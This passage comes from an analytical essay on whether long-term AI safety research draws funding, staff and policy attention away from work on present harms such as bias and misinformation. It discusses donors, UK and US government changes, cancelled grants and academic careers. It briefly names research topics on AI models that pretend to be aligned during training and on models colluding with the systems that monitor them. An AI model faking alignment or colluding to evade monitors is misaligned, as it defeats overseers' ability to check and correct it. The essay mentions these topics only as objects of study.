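The fixed-pool model is more plausible for governments, because parliaments and summits have limited time. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that influential international initiatives concentrated on abstract, mainly hypothetical problems and overlooked well-documented harms. They call this a "visibility gap". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI that seems human, treats the headline experiments as evidence about individuals and the effects on agendas, funding and expertise as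 unresolved.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) lists safety and security among the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, while only 27% of countries have a framework on AI's environmental effects, and 83% of those frameworks are not binding. These figures don't show what caused the gap in coverage. At least one present concern also received more attention over the same period, as 29 more countries now address gender and AI than in the index's first edition. The technical safeguards that governments favour may also be aimed at ordinary security problems.

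### Gaps in the reasoning

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from articles and blog posts in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Critics say that talk of existential risk has increased investment in AI, given technology executives more influence over policy, and shifted companies' public statements and politicians' bills towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of these is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws effort away from present harms.

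Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of AI. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes, a present harm, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

These are good reasons to doubt the causal claim, but they don't disprove it. The deepfake bills show that politicians did something about present harms, but a critic could reply that they would otherwise have done more. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after that spring's warnings about extinction. The review has the same weakness as counting newspaper articles.

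Grunewald used a statistical model of Google searches that controlled for general interest in AI. Most topics showed no clear effect. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount. Grunewald concedes that the model probably leaves out other causes.

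Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the paper acknowledges that some trade-offs are likely. Someone worried about discrimination might want developers to spend their time removing bias from training data, while someone worried about loss of control might think this would do nothing to prevent it. The conclusion "not always zero-sum" therefore allows that some cases are zero-sum, and a centre's director needs to know which ones.

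### Whose money and whose careers

In an early reply about resources on the Future of Life Institute's website, *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considered media attention, funding and talent separately. Krakovna conceded that the media might have to choose between immediate and longer-term concerns, and would have been happy for them to stop writing about superintelligence. Krakovna saw funding differently, because donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk wanted to reduce risks from advanced AI and were unlikely to pay for safety work that did not apply to it. Krakovna compared funding for the two kinds of work to two growing pies that hardly overlapped.

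If donors to long-term research would not fund work on present harms instead, closing a long-term programme would not release its money for audits of hiring software. This argument is convincing for a donor with one fixed concern, but less so for a foundation that decides each year how much to spend on AI, or for a government with a single AI safety budget. Such funders could spend their money on either kind of research, so a count of research money should separate it from money that donors would give only to one cause.

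Donors' grant records would show more reliably than their stated interests whether long-term research takes money from work on present harms. If a foundation's grants for work on discrimination fell when it took up existential risk, compared with those of similar foundations that did not, the two fields draw on some of the same money. Rejected applications would help too, because they show what a funder was seriously considering. Researchers could also study what happened when a long-term donor suddenly stopped paying. If the people it had supported moved into fairness research, the two fields draw on the same pool of researchers, even if they don't share funding.

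Krakovna thought the "brain drain" into long-term safety was negligible because the field was tiny, and because people who cared about social justice would choose different problems from people who cared about the distant future. The field is much larger now, and people's interests are not always so fixed. Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary student who could have ended up in either community. People also move from long-term safety to present harms, as when Mila's AI Safety Studio turned to chatbots and suicide.

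Even if resources could move from long-term research to present harms, they would not necessarily do more good there. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, from a list of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The leading choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even the top share was only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random. The experts' concerns also spanned both present harms and long-term risks. Extra resources may do little for a worrying problem if it already has plenty of researchers or is very hard to do anything about.

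### The same accusation in reverse

Some people think attention to present harms distracts from long-term risks. In The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024), Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that technology companies had shifted attention away from threats to human survival and so delayed the strict rules needed to prevent them. Häggström found that such complaints, at least about researchers' work, were much rarer than complaints from the ethics side.

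Tegmark's claim rests on the same four premises with the two kinds of work swapped, and it has even less evidence behind it. Friedrich's student survey tested for an effect in this direction and found no loss of concern about AI safety, but it was too small to rule one out. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* confirms that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, but they may have turned to economic growth rather than discrimination, in which case both kinds of research lost attention.

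Kayser-Bril and Tegmark both think companies benefit from a distraction, but they disagree about what the distraction is. Each could cite weak regulation as proof, but it is poor evidence for either view because it fits both.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) gives a reason to think that preparing for severe risks would do more good. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten everyone, Price suggests a limit no higher than the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly 1 in 10 million.

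That is a strong argument against dismissing existential risk. But it doesn't show how many researchers should work on the risk, or that studying bias delays preparations for it. Price accepts that time and money are finite and recommends working on both problems together.

### Counting posts

Experiments on readers can't show whether long-term research displaces work on present harms within a centre. If a university funds ten posts, appointing an alignment researcher to one of them means not appointing someone else, however much the public worries about bias. If a donor funds an eleventh post, nobody loses a place, but the new researcher may still compete with colleagues for the director's time and for doctoral students.

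Researchers could compare centres that narrowly won a grant for long-term safety with centres that narrowly missed one. Funders often score applications, and luck probably plays a large part in which borderline applications succeed. The researchers would count the people working on present harms at each centre in the year before the decision and four years after it.

Suppose centres that win grants for long-term research go from an average of six people working on present harms to five, while centres that apply unsuccessfully go from six to seven. The grants have then reduced research on present harms by about two posts per centre, although a before-and-after comparison of the winners alone would show a loss of one. If both groups go from six to seven, the grants have not reduced it. Repeating the comparison with grants for work on present harms would test Tegmark's claim in the same way.

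Hiring records could show whether appointing an alignment researcher took a post away from work on present harms. When a job is open to researchers in both areas, the committee usually has a second choice. The appointment did take a post away if that person studied discrimination, but probably didn't if they also worked on alignment.

The study would need to cover several funders and countries to find enough borderline cases. Many researchers do both kinds of work, so people who did not know which centres had won funding would have to read each researcher's recent projects and estimate how much of the researcher's time went to each kind. Universities would also have to release confidential shortlists, perhaps with everything removed except the candidates' research topics.

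## How funders, governments and academic careers shift the balance

A director can choose between hiring a bias researcher and an alignment researcher only if someone will fund either position, and often no one will. Donors offer money for particular questions, governments rename or cancel programmes, and young researchers must consider which papers will get them a permanent job. In the past few years, most of these pressures have pushed universities towards long-term safety, although American officials have turned against the words "safety" and "fairness".

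### What safety donors pay for

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it helped to launch CHAI, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

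University centres will probably see less of this growth than the totals suggest. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Redwood would receive about $35 million a year, nearly fifteen times the annual value of CHAI's largest known grant, a five-year renewal. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

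The donor's open calls are a better guide to what it wants from academics. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, for technical safety research in 21 areas. The list did not include bias or disinformation, though the donor expected to fund some projects outside it. The donor marked eight areas as favourites, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training. It set a higher bar for three others, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

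Those two subjects are among the most long-term on the list. So even a donor worried about superintelligence preferred experiments on today's models. A centre that followed this money would move away from both bias research and the slow theoretical work that once seemed to need a centre of its own.

The type of grant also matters. Open Philanthropy listed general support for research organisations outside universities, which they can spend as they choose. For academics it listed research expenses, single projects lasting up to two years, and start-up money for new laboratories. A professor can do a lot with a project grant, but it doesn't fund a change in a centre's research priorities.

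Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gives less but concentrates more on academic research. Its first safety round gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The recipients included Yoshua Bengio and Princeton's Arvind Narayanan, who is well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $5 million or more for larger ones, and said it was most interested in the larger ones.

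Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) also lists what the programme will not fund: policy and governance, methods for authenticating content, research on fairness, accountability and bias that is "not tied to the questions in the agenda", and safeguards that filter a model's inputs or outputs. The programme would probably have rejected Mila's suicide filter, which is a safeguard of this kind.

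Every programme needs limits, so these exclusions don't show hostility to research on present harms. Schmidt Sciences (2025) also announced more than $18 million for 28 scholars in AI2050, a broader fellowship programme that covers subjects from medical research to more trustworthy models. Coefficient Giving likewise has a separate call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) gives the call's total as $10 million to $30 million. Even the upper figure is about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

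Safety funding is also less secure than its recent growth makes it look. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of donations, which could reach $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. If much of that money comes from people who own shares in AI companies, a fall in those companies' value would shrink the budget for safety research. Relying on these donors would also give researchers a financial interest in the success of the companies they examine, even if no donor asked them to soften a finding.

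### How the money changes a campus

At Ohio State University in March 2026, a senior fundraiser introduced academics to two philanthropic funders, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. According to *Event Recap* (2026), from the university's data analytics institute (TDAI), Ohio State researchers had already won $500,000 and $92,364 from Schmidt for safety research, and over $800,000 from Coefficient for work on subjects such as models colluding with the systems that monitor them.

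About $1.4 million is not much for a large university, but it came without anyone at Ohio State having to found an AI safety centre. Professors heard about some well-funded questions and applied, and their students will presumably write theses on them. Researchers who study discrimination can look for other funders in the university's database of more than 800 private funding opportunities, though the university probably won't hold a seminar about those funders.

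Researchers can also adapt their interests to fit a funding call. Aylin Caliskan, who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, is known for research on bias in language technology. She won $300,000 from Schmidt's safety programme to study motivated reasoning, in which a language model, like a person, reasons its way towards a conclusion it already favours. One aim of the project is to make models fairer, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). So although the programme excludes bias research, it can fund work on fairness that is part of a study of how models reason. An audit of one city's hiring software would be much less likely to win funding, because it would teach safety researchers little about models in general.

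Limits on overhead also affect whether universities welcome a funder's money. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, a project's share of expenses such as buildings and accounting, at 10%. If a project has direct costs of $1 million and the university charges overhead as a percentage of them, Schmidt adds at most $100,000. A public grant with a 50% rate would add up to $500,000. A centre can therefore gain three researchers while its university has to find $400,000 elsewhere to house them, so administrators may be less enthusiastic about the grant than the centre's director expects.

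### Public money for both kinds of work

Public programmes have been more supportive of research on present harms. In Britain, the Arts and Humanities Research Council funds BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), which is led from the University of Edinburgh and brings artists, humanities scholars and other researchers into work on responsible AI. BRAID has £15.9 million for 2022 to 2028, or about £2.7 million a year. In 2023, Britain's research funding agency also announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a wider network led from Southampton.

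The closest British counterpart for long-term research is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in 2025. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the project had over £27 million and had made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries. Britain's two programmes for responsible AI together have more money than the Alignment Project, but spread it over more years and a far wider range of subjects.

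Some of the alignment money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Canada's CIFAR, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. OpenAI says its contribution has no influence on which projects get funded, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports.

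That may well be true of individual decisions, but the company still helped decide that an extra £5.6 million would go to alignment rather than discrimination or labour conditions. The field is also small, so the same people often have several roles. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University sits on the fund's advisory board, was on OpenAI's board when Schmidt announced its first grants, and was among the recipients of those grants. None of this is improper, but a critic of OpenAI who applied to the fund might reasonably want to know who was involved in its decisions.

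Companies and philanthropists started a smaller joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023 with over $10 million. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the university projects are research at Illinois on the hacking abilities of AI agents and research at Toronto on how groups of agents punish one another for breaking rules.

The US government has also funded work on trustworthy AI. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) began in May 2023 with $20 million from the National Science Foundation and the standards agency NIST (TRAILS, 2025). It studies how to involve the public in designing AI. In July 2025, after both federal sponsors had changed their policies on such subjects, TRAILS still announced seven new projects. The University of Maryland's *TRAILS Awards More Than $515K for Trustworthy AI Research* describes a later round.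 This suggests that a multi-year grant, once approved, can sometimes outlast a change of government.

### Britain drops bias from its institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control, as quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute would focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

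Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), said that the team had always concentrated on security and that the department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. That scheme was rather small, having opened in 2023 with up to £400,000.

The 2023 aim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 account, though less so if the institute never did much about bias. In that case, the renaming dropped a stated aim more than it cut existing work. The renaming did not end research on how AI affects society. Researchers from the institute helped to run the large British study of political persuasion, which appeared after the renaming and is directly useful to people who study disinformation. Fortune (2025) therefore went too far in reporting that the institute had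 explicitly stopped focusing on disinformation, a topic the government's announcement did not mention.

Loss of control remained on the list of risks, and the UK Parliament statement cites Bengio's safety report on the possibility that danger could come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. As a result, researchers at British universities who worked on loss of control gained a government institute that could give them grants, while colleagues working on bias had to apply to the research councils.

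### What NIST changed

In March 2025 NIST, the American federal standards agency, reportedly sent members of the consortium that worked with the US AI Safety Institute a new agreement, under which they were to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination in AI models.

Accounts differ on what NIST removed. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, writes that "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" disappeared from the list of skills that NIST expected of consortium members. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* describes an instruction to take the terms out of the researchers' objectives, which would be a stronger demand. The Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025) supports Smith's milder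 version, saying only that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, deleted the words from an appeal for collaborators. On any of these accounts, a professor could still study fairness with other money, but a university that valued its place in the consortium had a reason to describe the work differently.

Smith directs a responsible AI initiative in the same Berkeley laboratory that houses CHAI, and argues that calling fairness research ideological misunderstands it. Smith and colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Its replies to varieties other than standard American and British English showed 9% worse comprehension and 25% more demeaning content. An engineer with no interest in politics would want to fix a product that understands some customers less well than others. But officials may accept the finding as a performance problem and still refuse to fund anything with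 "fairness" in the title.

Safety researchers were also at risk, because the word "safety" was on the list too. Biometric Update reported plans to dismiss 497 NIST employees, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. In February 2025, Fortune discussed whether cuts at the agency would severely weaken its AI safety institute. The institute survived, but the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2025, according to Brookings, the government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks.

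The consortium itself went quiet, and NIST had never published records of its meetings or results, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, put more emphasis on innovation and adoption, and asked existing members to sign an amendment if they wanted to stay. NIST expected work to resume properly in August.

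One of its six new task groups will look for ways to deal with misinformation, leaked information and faulty reasoning in language models. Another restarts work on chemical and biological security. The misinformation group has "bias effects" in its name, but its purpose is to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. So the US government still wants research on unreliable AI when it might mislead intelligence staff, but is less interested when the people affected are jobseekers or benefits claimants.

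### Cancelled grants

Taking back money that a university has already budgeted is more severe than changing the words in an agreement. On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main source of public money for American computer science, began ending grants that no longer matched its priorities, such as those on diversity and misinformation. It said it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to restrict Americans' free speech. By that summer it had ended more than 1,500 grants. Education programmes lost the most, so only a small part of the total concerned AI. The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* reported that by that spring the government as a whole had already cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants for touching on diversity.

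After researchers at the University of California sued, federal judge Rita Lin ordered the NSF and two other agencies in June 2025 to restore grants they had cancelled over diversity or without giving specific reasons. The order protected researchers at Berkeley but not their colleagues at universities in other states. In August another judge refused to order the NSF to restore grants in a case brought by 16 states. Three weeks later the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about medical research, that challenges to cancelled grants probably belong in a different court, which handles claims for money. Whether a misinformation researcher got a grant back could therefore depend on where they worked and which judge heard the case.

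The NSF's cuts did not target long-term safety research, but when the government punished a whole university, researchers there could lose grants whatever their field. At the end of July 2025 the agency suspended about 300 grants worth $108 million at the University of California, Los Angeles, as part of the government's dispute with the university over antisemitism. Two weeks later, Lin ordered the agency to restore them. The government also froze or ended more than $2 billion of research funding at Harvard, and a judge ruled in September that this was unlawful.

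### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The government never cancelled the Stanford Internet Observatory, so no court order could have restored it. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, founded it in 2019 to study online abuse. Its staff worked with the University of Washington and other partners to track false claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections. In December 2023 they reported finding images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge image dataset that developers had used to train image generators.

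Republicans in Congress accused the observatory of helping the government censor Americans. A House committee led by Jim Jordan demanded the observatory's records, and conservative groups sued. Stamos stepped down as its leader in late 2023, and Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that the observatory was being wound down and that Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal fees to defend it.

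Stanford denied it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants would soon run out, and the observatory's child safety work, academic journal and annual conference would continue under a new leader. It also said lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling legitimate research. DiResta, writing in the *New York Times*, blamed politically motivated investigations for what had happened, and Jordan called the news a victory for free speech.

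Both accounts could be right. A centre that produces widely used research can usually replace grants that run out, but donors may hesitate to support a group whose emails could end up before a committee. Less than two weeks after Platformer's report, the Supreme Court dismissed the main lawsuit about government pressure on social media companies, because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure had harmed them. By then Stanford had lost the people who led its election research.

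### Jobs, computers and access

Academic careers reward some kinds of work more than others. Computer science departments usually judge young researchers by their papers at the large machine learning conferences. A paper on the robustness of language models fits those conferences well. A hiring committee that doesn't know FAccT may not know how to judge a paper published there, and two years of interviews with benefits claimants may produce only one such paper. Much of the discussion of theoretical work on loss of control takes place on online forums, and few committees count forum posts.

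Researchers who work in both fields have to satisfy reviewers from each, who may want different evidence and references. The safest plan for a doctoral student is to stay in one field until tenure, by which time most of their friends and collaborators will be in that field too. A joint centre can encourage students to work in both, but it usually can't promise them a job.

The start-up packages Open Philanthropy offered could influence individual appointments. Suppose a department has one vacancy and two equally good candidates, one of whom studies alignment and may bring $1 million for a laboratory. The department could prefer that candidate for the money alone, even if it has no view about existential risk.

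Company salaries have the opposite effect, especially on people with technical skills. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 71% of people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 went into industry, compared with 41% in 2011. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme about $250 million over four years. That offer was an extreme outlier, but much smaller ones can still make it hard for universities to hire. Safety nonprofits now compete for staff too, since Coefficient Giving encourages organisations it funds to consider paying more. A centre may therefore lose an alignment researcher to an organisation with the same donor. Sociologists and philosophers get fewer such offers, so near-term work may keep its staff longer despite having less money.

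Almost everyone in a university is short of computing power, and donors have begun to supply it. For its first safety funding round, Schmidt Sciences arranged computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. In 2026 it offered its own processors, help from software engineers and credits for using companies' models. This support helps researchers who run thousands of tests on an agent, but not those who need to pay 2,000 people to talk to a chatbot or spend a year in a welfare office. It therefore favours computational research, whichever risk is being studied.

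Credits also only let researchers send a model questions and read its answers. That is enough to test whether the model insults speakers of a dialect, but not to examine its internal workings, so university interpretability research depends heavily on models whose developers publish the weights. Credits usually don't cover models that a company hasn't released. The company can also change or withdraw a model before anyone has repeated an experiment, which is a nuisance for both fields.

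### Which work each pressure affects

The pressures differ in how they fall on the two kinds of work.

| Pressure | Near-term harm | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety donors | Mostly outside their calls unless the project also bears on alignment | Fast growth, with the biggest grants going outside universities |
| British government | Bias is outside the security institute's remit, but other public programmes cover it | More support, especially where it overlaps with security |
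| NIST | No more encouragement to study discrimination; unreliable output still of interest | "Safety" removed from names and agreements, though testing continues |
| NSF cuts | Misinformation and diversity research named as targets | Affected when the government acts against a whole university |
| Investigations and lawsuits | Election research badly exposed | Less exposed, because it seldom touches elections |
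| Academic careers | Slow studies, and conferences that some departments undervalue | Strong pull from companies and nonprofits |
| Computing and access | Paying participants is often the bigger cost | Needs model internals and unreleased models |

The NSF and lawsuit rows describe the United States, and the pressures in them might barely affect a centre in Edinburgh or Montreal. The table also leaves out how quickly these pressures change. A donor's call lasts a few months and a government a few years, but training a doctoral student takes about five years, so a centre that shifts its focus with each change will keep producing experts in whatever was popular when they started.

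### Whether a mixed portfolio protects a centre

Directors often say that working on both present harms and long-term safety makes a centre more likely to survive, since if one funder leaves, the other remains. Splitting the same income between two funders does make losing everything less likely, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. If a centre gets $2 million a year from one funder, who has a 10% chance of withdrawing, it has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it instead gets $1 million from each of two funders, and each independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, but the centre now has an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is $200,000 in both cases.

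The calculation's first weakness is that it assumes the funders' decisions are independent. NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" together, and the suspensions in Los Angeles applied regardless of research topic. If both funders always withdrew at the same time, the chance of losing all funding would again be 10%. Two American public agencies are therefore a much weaker safeguard than one agency and one foundation, or funders in two countries.

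The second weakness is that most funding comes with conditions on how it can be spent. If a centre loses a misinformation grant, an alignment grant can keep the centre open and pay for its administrator and seminar series, but it usually can't pay the misinformation researchers, so they leave. If this happens several times, a mixed centre could become a specialised one without anybody deciding that it should.

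Something like that happened at the Stanford observatory, although its two subjects were both present harms. Its child safety work, which politicians of both parties could support, continued after its election research collapsed. Having a broad programme saved part of the observatory, but the attack on the election research used up money and time that could have gone to the rest of its work.

Donors can also make it harder for a centre to combine the two kinds of research. For its larger grants, Schmidt Sciences gives priority to projects that are clearly a main focus for the lead researcher. This makes sense if the aim is to get the research finished, but it puts a professor who spends half the week on discrimination at a disadvantage. A centre can avoid this problem by hiring specialists of both kinds, but the two groups will then have less contact with each other.

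The best protection is probably money that the centre can move between subjects. If a university pays for two of a centre's ten posts from its own budget, the director can use them to continue work on a threatened subject for a year or two while its researchers look for another grant. TRAILS had similar flexibility because it could keep making small grants of its own from its large multi-year award. To see how exposed a centre is, a director could list who pays for each post, cross out one funder at a time, and check who would still be there to study each subject.
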